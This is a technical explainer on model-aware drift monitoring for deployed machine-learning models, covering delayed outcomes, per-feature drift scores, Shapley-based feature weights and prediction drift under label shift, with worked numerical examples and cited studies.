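# Drift measures weighted by how much a model relies on each feature

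## How deployed models are monitored when outcomes are not yet known

Drift measures are statistics that compare the data a machine-learning model receives in use with the data its developers used to train or test it. Lenders, hospitals and online services compute them because circumstances change after a model goes live, for example when a bank advertises to younger borrowers, a laboratory buys a new analyser, or a web form gets a new default answer. Most such changes leave the model about as accurate as before, but a few make it much less accurate. Model-aware drift measures, unlike ordinary ones, depend on the deployed model as well as the data, and are meant to raise an alarm only when a change affects something the model's predictions depend on.

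### Why outcomes arrive late or never

The obvious way to monitor a model is to count its mistakes. In *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) survey a decade of detectors that do this, and they see the main advantage of these detectors as reacting only when performance suffers. However, this method requires finding out the right answers quickly.

A deployed model's predictions often cannot be checked until the outcomes are known. For example, a model may estimate, as a patient leaves hospital, the risk of an unplanned return within 30 days. Nobody can check a low estimate until the 30 days are over, and even then the record may mislead. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation in which doctors see the estimate and can book a follow-up appointment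 five days after discharge. If the doctors trust the model, most high-risk patients get the appointment. When the appointment keeps a patient out of hospital, a correct warning is recorded as a false alarm. Testing the model would require knowing whether the patient would have returned without the appointment, which the records cannot show. Predictions change treatment on real wards too. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) cites evidence that alerts from TREWS, a sepsis warning system, made clinicians more likely to order a first antibiotic and quicker to do so.

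The wait for outcomes varies widely within medicine. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical systems at one large healthcare organisation. Outcomes took 1 to 3 days to arrive for a model that predicts deterioration on the ward, 3 to 14 days for a sepsis model, and 2 to 8 weeks for a diagnostic aid.

Outcomes take longer to arrive in credit scoring. FICO's *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2* describes how the company's analysts develop its credit score. They take a consumer's credit file at one date, then use the same person's file 24 months later to classify them as a good or bad payer. The Federal Reserve describes the same window for the rival VantageScore, whose developers used borrowers' characteristics from June 2003 and their repayment records from June 2005. A lender that starts using a new score and judges it by that definition waits two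 years for its first full set of outcomes.

Some outcomes are never known, such as how a rejected loan applicant would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that accepted applicants are the ones the scoring model rated least risky, so testing on them alone overstates the model's performance. The share of missing outcomes can be large. FICO found that among consumers with a debt collection or an adverse public record on file but no earlier credit account, only 18.8% had any repayment behaviour to classify two years later.

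Monitors therefore fall back on what exists at the moment of prediction, namely the model's inputs and its outputs.

### Which shifts do harm

A monitor compares *live data*, the inputs to the deployed model whose outcomes are not yet known, with *reference data*, usually training or validation data. Here $x$ denotes all the inputs for a case and $y$ denotes its outcome.

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of $x$ changes while the probability of each outcome given $x$ stays the same. For example, a lender gets more self-employed applicants, but a self-employed applicant with a given income and history defaults as often as before. Under *concept shift*, the relation between $x$ and $y$ changes, as when a recession makes that same applicant more likely to default. Bayram and colleagues found that writers use several names for the same kind of change and sometimes apply one name to different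 kinds. "Drift" and "shift" are mostly interchangeable.

Covariate and concept shift are distinguished by the data alone, but whether a shift does damage also depends on the model. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the model's expected loss on the distribution where it performed acceptably as a benchmark, and treats a rise too far above it as the sign of harm. Similarly, a *harmful shift* is one that raises the deployed model's expected error, meaning its average error over all the cases it is likely to meet. Any other shift is *benign*. In practice, people also need a tolerance, since nobody can measure an error rate exactly.

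Two shifts of the same size can have opposite effects on a model's error. Suppose a model errs on 5% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones, and the reference data contain equal numbers of each, so its overall error is 12.5%. If the self-employed share grows to 60% under covariate shift, the error rises to $0.4 \times 5\% + 0.6 \times 20\% = 14\%$. If the salaried share grows to 60% instead, the error falls to 11%.

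### Scoring one feature at a time

The usual monitor scores each input variable, or feature, separately by how far its live distribution has moved from its reference distribution. Four such scores are common.

- The *population stability index* (PSI) sorts the values into bins and adds up, over the bins, the change in each bin's share multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old.
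- The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov* statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, that is, between the shares of cases at or below any given value.
- The *Jensen-Shannon* divergence measures how far each distribution lies from the average of the two, and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap (with logarithms to base 2).
- The *Wasserstein* distance is the average distance, in the feature's own units, by which one would have to move the values of one distribution to turn it into the other.

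PSI is easy to work by hand. With reference shares $p_i$ and live shares $q_i$,

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

If a feature's data shifts from a 50/50 split between two bins to 60/40, the first bin adds $0.1 \times \ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.018$ to the PSI and the second adds $-0.1 \times \ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.022$, which is positive because both the change and the logarithm are negative. The PSI is about 0.04. Under a rule of thumb from credit scoring, a PSI below 0.1 means the feature is stable and one above 0.25 means it has changed a lot, so this feature would count as stable.

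The applicants in the earlier example also went from 50/50 to 60/40. Their PSI is 0.04 whether the model's error rises to 14% or falls to 11%, because the formula doesn't use the model. The other three scores don't use it either.

### Hundreds of features, hundreds of alarms

Tracking one score for one feature is manageable, but commercial models often have hundreds of features, and monitoring tools treat them alike by default. The service described in Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* monitors every categorical and numerical feature by default, each with an alert threshold of 0.3.

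Unnecessary alarms have several causes. The simplest is chance. A team that runs a significance test at the 5% level on each of 300 features should expect about 15 alarms per run when nothing has changed. A stricter level reduces these false alarms, but it does not solve the problem of real changes that are too small to matter, which large samples make easy to detect. With 100,000 reference cases and 100,000 live ones, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at the 5% level rejects when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is about 0.006, or six cases in a thousand. Features also change together. A campaign aimed at younger borrowers shifts age, income, length of credit history and number of accounts on the same day, so the team gets several alerts for one cause.

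Raising every threshold is a poor way to reduce alerts. If a yes/no feature's drift score is the largest change in any category's share, a threshold of 0.3 means that a feature starting at a 50/50 split triggers no alert until the split passes 80/20. That may be about right for a feature that hardly affects the predictions, but it is very lax for the feature that determines most of them.

There is direct evidence that tests for change alone do badly at distinguishing harmful shifts from benign ones. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, compared sixteen detectors, including their own, on 14 datasets with a known shift, using two pretrained models for tabular data. They called a shift harmful if accuracy dropped by more than about 4.8 percentage points, a margin they derived from the size of their samples, and benign otherwise, which gave seven of each. They set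 every detector to raise false alarms on about 5% of unshifted batches. The deep-kernel test D-MMD, a general test for a difference between two samples, caught nearly all the harmful shifts but also raised alarms on practically every batch in five of the seven benign datasets, including a census dataset on which the model's accuracy had risen by 9.4 points.

A much simpler detector, which uses only the model's confidence in its top answer, raised no alarm on more than half the batches in five of the seven benign shifts and still detected most of the harmful shifts. However, it raised an alarm every time on the census dataset, and Nguyen and colleagues' own method raised one on nearly every batch of a benign shift in bank-marketing data.

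The evidence from the hospital systems also supports this, though less directly. In Kopanitsa's study, worsening risk estimates were mainly associated with missing inputs, late data and unavailable features. Shifts in patient demographics were weakly and inconsistently associated with the decline in all four systems. This is an observational result from one organisation, but it fits the general complaint that a monitor which weights a change in patients' age as heavily as a missing laboratory value will lead people to look in the wrong place.

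Model-aware measures therefore weight each feature's shift by how much the model relies on that feature. The obvious drawback is that a feature the model ignores may still be related to the outcome, but the weighting could cut the list of alerts to a length that a team can investigate. People have done this in four main ways.

- *Prediction drift* measures apply a drift score to the model's outputs, so that a change in the inputs registers only if it changes the distribution of predictions.
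- *Importance-weighted drift* keeps the score for each feature but multiplies it by the feature's importance, a number fixed in advance for how much the model's predictions or accuracy depend on that feature.
- *Attribution drift* measures split each prediction into shares credited to the individual features, and compare those shares between reference and live data.
- *Representation-based* measures, for neural networks, track the internal quantities that feed the output and disregard the directions of change that the output layer cancels out.

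### What no monitor can guarantee without outcomes

All four families work without outcomes, so they share a limit. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that even perfect knowledge of the reference data, outcomes included, and of the distribution of live inputs is not enough to determine an arbitrary model's live accuracy. That requires further assumptions about how inputs relate to outcomes in the live data. The result concerns accuracy estimates, but it also applies to alarms because the same live inputs can go with a higher or lower error.

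In a hypothetical example, a lender's model predicts default whenever an applicant has a missed payment on file, which is its only input. In the reference data, 50% of applicants have a missed payment, and in the live data 60% do. This could be covariate shift, in which applicants with a missed payment become more common but default at the same rate as before. It could also be *label shift*, in which the mix of outcomes changes but the distribution of inputs within each outcome stays the same. In that case, defaulters could have risen from 40% to 60% of applicants, while 80% of defaulters and 30% of repayers still have a missed payment.

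| Per 1,000 applicants | Reference data | Live data under covariate shift | Live data under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, defaults | 320 | 384 | 480 |
| Missed payment, repays (error) | 180 | 216 | 120 |
| No missed payment, defaults (error) | 80 | 64 | 120 |
| No missed payment, repays | 420 | 336 | 280 |
| Model's error | 26% | 28% | 24% |

The shift is harmful under the first explanation and benign under the second. The live inputs are the same in both cases, and so is everything computed from the inputs and the model, including predictions and attributions. A monitor without outcomes therefore gives the same result in both cases, and that result is wrong in one of them.

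Concept shift can be harder to detect, because the inputs need not change. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that its own attribution-based method cannot detect a pure concept shift, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged and can be revealed only by data with outcomes. Methods that estimate accuracy from the model's own stated probabilities have a related weakness. The best-known open-source one, from the company NannyML, is valid only while those probabilities match the real frequencies. They stop matching when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, and the accuracy estimate is then typically too high, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026).

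Monitoring without labels depends on assumptions. Garg and colleagues show that if the shift is pure covariate shift, and the live data contain no kind of case that was absent from the reference data, one can compute the live error by reweighting the reference cases to match the live mix, as in the calculation with salaried and self-employed applicants. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proves detection guarantees for a monitor called D3M, under assumptions about both the shift and the true outcomes. Such conditions may not hold in practice. Nguyen and colleagues proved that their detector's signal separates shifted from unshifted data when the shift is severe enough, then estimated whether the theorem's condition held on ten of their benchmarks. It held on none of them, although the detector still worked on many.

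## What it means for a feature to matter to a model

A monitor that weights each feature's shift by how much the model relies on it needs a measure of that reliance. Tools usually call this measure "feature importance", but people use the term for three different things.

### Relevance to the output, the outcome and the drift

A feature is relevant to a model's *output*, and is called a *used feature*, if changing it can change the prediction. It is relevant to the *outcome* if it helps predict what actually happens, and to the *drift* if it helps tell old data from new.

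A feature can be relevant to the outcome without affecting the model's output, and the reverse can also happen. A lender may leave age out of its model for legal reasons even though younger applicants default more often. Conversely, a model trained on a few hundred loans may add risk for everyone who applied at a branch where three borrowers happened to default, even though the branch has no bearing on repayment.

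A feature can also drift without mattering to the model or the outcome. Mougan and colleagues simulated three independent features and an outcome equal to the product of the first two plus noise. They trained a model on these data and then added 1 to the third feature in 50,000 new cases. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test easily detected the shift in that feature but found no difference in the model's predictions or their attributions. Conversely, a feature can matter without drifting, as when income drives both predictions and repayment but its distribution stays the same.

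One way to measure a feature's relevance to the drift is to train a second model, a *domain classifier*, to tell reference cases from live ones, and see which features it relies on. *On the Fine Structure of Drifting Features* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) uses the same idea to separate features that introduce a drift from features that drift only because others do. In the earlier example of a campaign aimed at younger borrowers, credit histories get shorter because the applicants are young. Once an analyst knows an applicant's age, the length of the credit history may give no further clue to whether the case is a reference case or a live one. Age would then be *drift-inducing* and credit history *faithfully drifting*. The analyst would know which alert to look into first, but not whether the lender's model uses either feature.

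The three notions are easy to mix up. Porwik, Orczyk and Japkowicz (2025), in *Improving the Performance of the Feature Drift Detector by LASSO Observation*, describe their detector, FIDD, as model-aware, but it measures each feature's relevance to the outcome and never examines how the classifier uses its features. For each new chunk of data, FIDD fits a Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero, and raises an alarm when a feature's rank in the Lasso changes too much. A separate random forest makes the predictions, and FIDD's rankings would be the same whichever classifier was in use. The rankings also require outcomes for every chunk, as Porwik and colleagues acknowledge when they call the method supervised.

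### Three numbers that serve as weights

Tools mostly take their weights from split gain, permutation importance or Shapley values. The one-question model from the previous section, which predicts default whenever an applicant has a missed payment on file, is simple enough that we can compute all three by hand.

*Split gain* applies to models built from decision trees. A tree divides cases into groups through successive splits, each meant to make outcomes within the groups more similar. The Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of defaulters. In the reference data 40% of applicants default, so the impurity is $2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. Splitting on missed payments gives two equal groups with default rates of 64% and 16%, and their average impurity is 0.365. The gain is the reduction in impurity, 0.115. In a larger model, a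 feature's total gain is the sum of the gains from all its splits, each weighted by the share of cases that reach it.

Split gain takes little extra computation because training already produces it. But it is calculated from the training data, so a feature scores higher if it helped the model memorise noise. A feature with many distinct values offers more chances for this to happen than a yes/no feature.

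*Permutation importance* is the accuracy a model loses when one feature's values are shuffled among the cases and everything else stays the same. If the missed-payment flags are shuffled, the model still predicts default for half the applicants, but its predictions are no longer related to who defaults. Its error rises from 26% to 50%, so the importance is 24 percentage points.

Permutation importance needs outcomes, so a monitor has to compute it on reference data. It also mixes relevance to the output with relevance to the outcome, which can make it misleading as a weight for drift. Suppose the outcome is $x_1$ plus noise, and an overfitted model predicts $x_1 + 0.5x_2$, where $x_2$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is unrelated to both $x_1$ and the outcome. Shuffling $x_2$ replaces one irrelevant number with another, so its permutation importance is exactly zero. If the mean of $x_2$ then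 rises by 2 in the live data, predictions rise by 1 on average and the mean squared error also rises by 1, but a drift measure weighted by permutation importance would ignore the shift.

*Shapley values* start from single predictions. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. According to *shapr* (2025), a paper on the software package of that name, Štrumbelj and Kononenko first used them to explain model predictions in 2010. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP, published in 2017, made them popular in machine learning.

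Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the expected prediction for a case when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The attribution to feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The formula gives the change in the expected prediction when feature $i$ is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

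The attributions have a useful property called *efficiency*:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

The Shapley values for a case add up to its prediction minus the average prediction. Every order of revealing the features starts with none known, where the best guess is the average prediction, and ends with all of them known, where the guess is the prediction itself, so the changes along the way must add up to the difference.

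People get a feature's weight by averaging the absolute values of its attributions over the reference data. If the one-question model outputs 1 for default and 0 otherwise, its average prediction is 0.5. Each applicant with a missed payment gets an attribution of 0.5 and each applicant without one gets −0.5, so the mean absolute value is 0.5. The same feature in the same model scores 0.115, 0.24 or 0.5 depending on the measure. Only the relative sizes within one measure are meaningful, so it makes sense to rescale the weights to add up to 1 before using them.

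Even the relative sizes of Shapley values can mislead when features interact. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian et al., 2020) gives the example of a model that multiplies independent features, each with mean zero. The expected prediction is zero until every feature is known, so the last feature revealed gets all the credit. Shapley values average over every order in which the features could be revealed, and each feature is last equally often, so they all get equal shares. If two features have values 10 and 0.1, the prediction is 1 and each gets 0.5, although adding 0.1 to the smaller one would double the prediction and adding 0.1 to the larger one would raise it by only 1%.

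Hinder and colleagues used simulations, where the right answer is known, to test how well importance measures identify the features that cause drift. They generated random networks of 35 features and shifted between one and five of them directly. They scored each measure by how well it ranked the drift-inducing features above the others, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the easiest setting, the median score was 0.81 for permutation importance, 0.59 for the trees' built-in importance and 0.99 for Boruta, a procedure that normalises the built-in importance. In the hardest setting, where more features shifted and the features were more densely linked, permutation importance scored 0.62, built-in importance 0.49 and Boruta 0.60.

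Maggio (2021) found a similar weakness in a small example in *Why is my data drifting?*, a post on the blog of the software company Dataiku. She overwrote four features with constant values in a quarter of the new cases in a census dataset, then trained a domain classifier. Shapley values ranked three of the four corrupted features at the top, while the built-in impurity-based importance ranked the features differently. This is only one dataset, but together with the simulations it is a reason to distrust built-in tree importance as a weight.

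### Two ways to remove a feature

The Shapley formula requires predictions with some features unknown, but most models need a value for every input. Software therefore fills in the missing values and averages the predictions. There are two main ways to choose those values.

The *interventional* way, also called marginal, draws the missing features from the whole reference population, whatever the values of the known ones. The *conditional* way, also called observational, draws them only from cases that match the known values:

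$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Here $x_S$ are the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ the missing features. If an applicant is known to be 20 and their credit history length is missing, the interventional way uses histories of all lengths, including 30 years, while the conditional way uses only histories that 20-year-olds have. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, note that the two agree when the features are independent but generally not otherwise.

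The difference matters most for features the model doesn't use. For example, the model $f(x) = x_1$ ignores its other input, $x_2$. Both features are standard normal (mean 0, variance 1) with a correlation of 0.8, so the expected value of $x_1$ given $x_2$ is $0.8x_2$. The case to explain has $x_1 = x_2 = 1$.

| Features known | Expected prediction, interventional | Expected prediction, conditional |
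|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two features can be revealed in either order. Under the interventional way, revealing $x_2$ never changes the expected prediction, so $x_1$ gets an attribution of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. Under the conditional way, revealing $x_2$ first raises the expected prediction from 0 to 0.8, and revealing it second adds nothing. The attribution of $x_2$ is the average, 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for $x_1$. In general, the conditional attributions are $x_1 - 0.4x_2$ for $x_1$ and $0.4x_2$ for $x_2$.

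Both pairs add up to the prediction, so we can't use efficiency to decide which is right. The mean absolute interventional attributions over the reference data are 0.80 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, and the conditional ones are 0.58 and 0.32. A monitor that used the interventional attributions as weights would ignore all drift in $x_2$. With the conditional ones, it would give $x_2$ 36% of the total weight, even though $x_2$ cannot change any prediction.

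### Whether an unused feature should get credit

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that a feature the model ignores should get no credit. They use the same model, $f(x) = x_1$, with two yes/no features that are always equal, and show that conditional attributions give the ignored feature a value of $1/4$ or $-1/4$. Their argument is causal. A model's inputs cause its output, so learning what one input does requires setting it while leaving the others as they were. This breaks the link between the inputs, as the interventional method does. It requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world, because the question is only about the model.

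They also ran simulations with linear models, in which interventional attributions came much closer to the right answer. But they defined the right answer for a feature as its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the mean, which is the interventional attribution of a linear model. The simulations therefore show how much the conditional values differ from the interventional ones, but they aren't independent evidence for either.

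Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, found the same effect with real data. Their linear model of diabetes ignored seven of its ten features, and conditional attributions gave credit to all seven. Shapley's theory guarantees zero credit for a player who never changes the value of the game, but the guarantee applies to the game $v$, not to the model $f$. In the conditional version, an ignored feature changes $v$ because knowing it helps to predict the features that the model uses.

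The objection to the interventional way is that it runs the model on cases that could not exist, such as the 20-year-old with a 30-year credit history. The model was not trained on such cases, so its predictions for them may be arbitrary, and those predictions enter the attributions. *shapr* warns that ignoring strong dependence between features is known to lead to misleading conclusions. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) supports the interventional way but, as its title suggests, tries to keep the interventions within realistic data.

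Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right attribution method depends on the purpose. To illustrate when the interventional method is useful, they trained a model to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution and set the top ones, up to ten, to their average values. The predicted odds of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. This result was nearly inevitable, because the test changes inputs one by one and records the model's output. But an applicant who asks why the bank's model refused them also wants to know how its output depends on its inputs.

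Their case for conditional attributions comes from biology. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso, which tends to pick one gene out of a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 true genes than ranking them by interventional ones, because conditional attributions gave credit to genes that the Lasso had dropped. This makes them more useful to a researcher deciding which genes to test next.

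Later papers have not settled the matter. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional form standard. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) defends it when the question is which features carry information about the prediction, and considers unrealistic inputs a drawback in that setting. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts found a third variant clearest, although it draws each missing feature independently and so creates even more unrealistic cases.

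For weighting drift, the interventional method fits better, because the aim is to ignore changes that can't affect the predictions. Conditional weights protect poorly against shifts in informative features that the model doesn't use, because they give a feature credit for carrying information about the model's prediction rather than about the outcome. Suppose the outcome in the worked example is $x_1 + x_3$, where $x_3$ is a third feature independent of the other two. Then $x_2$ still gets conditional credit, although it adds nothing once $x_1$ is known, and $x_3$, which the model omits, gets none under either method.

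To measure relevance to the outcome, a team can apply the Shapley formula as in *Feature Importance* (2023), which replaces the expected prediction with the error of the best possible forecast of the outcome from the features in $S$. The result then doesn't depend on the deployed model. But if the outcome is $x_1$ plus noise and the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is again 0.8, $x_2$ still gets 32% of the credit for reducing the error, though it adds no information beyond $x_1$. The team could instead measure how much the error grows when it leaves out one feature and refits the forecast, but two near-copies would then both score almost zero, because each can replace the other.

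Conditional values are also hard to compute, because software must estimate how every subset of features depends on the rest. Chen and colleagues needed six hours on a 2018 laptop to compute them for their gene data, even with a shortcut for linear models.

The label "SHAP" does not specify which version of the values a tool computes. Lundberg and Lee defined the values conditionally but approximated them interventionally, and both versions have been used since. The attribution-based drift method of Mougan and colleagues has a similar mismatch. It defines the values with a conditional expectation but depends on unused features getting a value of zero, which in general only the interventional version guarantees. Mougan and colleagues compared the two versions on four census tasks and found almost identical results. However, both the model and the detector were linear, and a linear detector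 can often undo the way conditional attributions spread credit among features, so the comparison provides little evidence about other kinds of model.

### Equally accurate models can rely on different features

The weights describe one fitted model, whichever measure a team picks. Suppose the outcome is $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise, with the same two features as before. Model A predicts $1.8x_1$ and model B predicts $1.8x_2$, each the best linear forecast from its one feature. Both have a mean squared error 0.36 above the noise variance. Model A's interventional weights are 100% for $x_1$ and 0% for $x_2$, and model B's are the reverse.

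Suppose a data feed fails and $x_1$ arrives as 0 for every case. Model A then predicts 0 for everyone, and its error above the noise rises tenfold to 3.6. Model B is unaffected. Interventional weights would rank this failure correctly for both models. Conditional weights would give $x_1$ 64% of the weight in model A but also 36% in model B, where the failure does no harm.

The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many different but equally good models the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The effect is hard to avoid when features are correlated, as they nearly always are in lending or medicine. Chen and colleagues saw a version of it in their gene data. When they replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which shares weight among correlated genes, the interventional ranking recovered more of the true genes, although the data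 and attribution method were the same.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) adds that importance computed from an inaccurate model need not reflect what matters in the real process. Such importance is still useful for monitoring the deployed model, because an inaccurate model's mistakes also depend on the features it uses. But the weights do not carry over when a lender retrains its model. If the new version relies on $x_2$ instead of $x_1$, a monitor that keeps the old weights will raise alarms about drift in $x_1$ and miss drift in $x_2$.

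## Drift in the distribution of predictions

Prediction drift is the simplest model-aware measure. It compares the model's outputs on the reference and live data, so a team does not need access to the model's inner workings.

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare organisation, monitored the input features of a model that predicts which chronic patients are at risk of hospitalisation. In mid-2023 the monitor raised an alarm for lactate dehydrogenase, a blood test, and an investigation traced the change to a new testing kit. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), a similar change in a more important feature could have affected the final score, which implies that this one hardly did. Monitoring only the predictions would probably have spared Clalit the investigation, but Clalit would also have missed the change in the laboratory's readings.

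### Scores, classes and decisions

Teams compute prediction drift on the scores themselves, on the share of cases in each predicted class, or on the share of cases above a decision threshold. These measures can give different results. Suppose a lender's model gives a risk score of 0.1 to 50% of applicants, 0.4 to 30% and 0.9 to 20%, and the lender refuses anyone above 0.5. In the live data the shares are 30%, 50% and 20%. The PSI of the scores is 0.20 and the average score rises from 0.35 to 0.41, but the share above the threshold is still 20%. With a threshold of 0.3, that share would have risen from 50% to 70%.

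There is no agreed alarm level for the PSI of a model's scores. The credit-scoring setup in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) raises an alarm when the PSI passes 0.25, although the paper treats 0.2 as standard. The setup's combined alert gives the scores a sixth of the weight and the features a third.

For models with many classes, a team can compare all the class probabilities or reduce each case's probabilities to one number. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, lists the highest probability and the entropy (how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes) as common choices for that number.

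Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* uses "prediction drift" to mean a significant change over time in a feature's attribution score. The corresponding setting takes an alert threshold for each feature but none for the output. In version 1 of the monitoring service, "inference drift" means a change in the input features. Google Cloud calls drift in the outputs "output inference data drift" and monitors it only in version 2, so a team that turns on drift detection in version 1 is not monitoring its model's predictions.

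### Label shift

Prediction drift is especially suited to detecting label shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a model that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays. For months it reports pneumonia in about 0.1% of patients, then in January it reports 5%. The disease causes what appears on the X-ray, so an outbreak changes how many patients have pneumonia but not what pneumonia looks like.

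Since the model is fixed and each class looks the same, the model also treats each class as it did before. If $\hat y$ is the predicted class, $p$ denotes the reference data and $q$ the live data, then

$$q(\hat y) = \sum_y p(\hat y \mid y)\, q(y).$$

The one-question lending model predicts default for 80% of defaulters and 30% of repayers. If the live default rate is $\pi$, it predicts default for a share $0.8\pi + 0.3(1-\pi)$ of applicants. At the reference default rate of 40%, this share is 50%. If the share rises to 60%, the only default rate that fits this formula is $\pi = 60\%$.

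Lipton and colleagues call this calculation *black box shift estimation* and the corresponding test, which compares predictions on reference and live data, *black box shift detection*. They prove that under label shift the outcome frequencies have changed if and only if the frequencies of the predicted classes have changed. The proof requires that every live outcome occurs in the reference data and that the confusion matrix, the table of how often the model predicts each class for each true class, is invertible. The model needn't be accurate or well calibrated. With two classes, the matrix is invertible as long as the model predicts default at different rates for defaulters and repayers. A model that predicts default for half of each group would do so for half of all applicants whatever the default rate.

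The estimate depends heavily on assuming label shift. If the rise in predicted defaults came from covariate shift instead, only 44.8% of applicants would default. Lipton and colleagues also note that, for any kind of shift, a change in the predictions means that the inputs have changed, but the data can change without changing the predictions.

They tested detection on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They removed a fraction of the fives from the training and validation images, trained a small neural network, and applied a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to its outputs. When they removed nothing, the test raised false alarms at the intended rate. When they removed half the fives, it detected the shift more often than a leading general-purpose test applied to the images, and it improved as they trained the network longer.

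Later work has mostly refined the estimate. Zhang and Batista (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, revise the estimated class frequencies after each new case and report better accuracy than maximum-likelihood methods on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Their method still assumes label shift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that label shift is common in medicine, because disease rates vary with the seasons and with public health measures, but cautions that black box estimation has assumptions and limitations. It proposes testing the outcome frequencies directly on a sample of cases with known outcomes. This takes fewer labeled cases than a test for concept shift, which must examine how outcomes relate to inputs.

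### Results on other kinds of shift

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested whether the method works when the label shift assumption does not hold. They altered images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 in ten ways, including adding noise, rotating the images and removing one class. They compared tests on the raw pixels, on several compressed versions of the images and on the outputs of an image classifier.

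Testing each class probability separately worked best. It detected 47% of the shifts with 50 live images and 79% with 10,000, compared with 26% and 72% for the raw pixels. Testing only the predicted class detected 12% and 57%. The class probabilities did worse when a single kernel test compared all the outputs jointly. With 50 images, that test detected only 25% of shifts from the class probabilities, compared with 40% from images compressed by an untrained neural network.

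Removing images of one class is pure label shift, and it was one of the hardest shifts to detect. The test on class probabilities detected it 7% of the time with 200 images and 70% with 10,000. So although the predictions must in theory move under label shift, the movement may be too small to detect in a modest sample. Rabanser and colleagues also took reference photographs of 100 objects from one side and live photographs from the other. Their tests detected a shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

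Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tried output tests on medical data, with mixed results. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to study a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. They chose a kernel test on the model's output probabilities after trying several combinations on artificial shifts. On real data, the test detected shifts when one hospital ordered two blood tests less often, and the model's performance dropped in several groups of patients. For respiratory patients, the model's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who died above a random one who survived, fell by 0.12. The test found no shift when two hospitals moved to a more sensitive troponin test, used to diagnose heart attacks. It also found none over the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole,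 a window that may be long enough to average away a short disruption, but two-week windows showed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested two public chest X-ray models on images distorted in 30 ways, including changes in brightness, blur and rotation. A test on the models' raw outputs raised an alarm in 52% of cases, compared with 97% for a test on a hidden layer. To find out which signals predicted harm, they fitted the relation between signal and harm on nine types of distortion in one model, then tested it on the tenth type in the other. The change in the average predicted probability was the best predictor of a rise in the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome.

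That result did not hold for losses in AUROC, which the hidden-layer test predicted best. This is plausible because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. Adding the same constant to every raw output changes all the predicted probabilities but leaves the ranking intact. Neither model met the accuracy threshold that Badea and colleagues had set in advance, so the results are weak evidence of how a good clinical model would behave.

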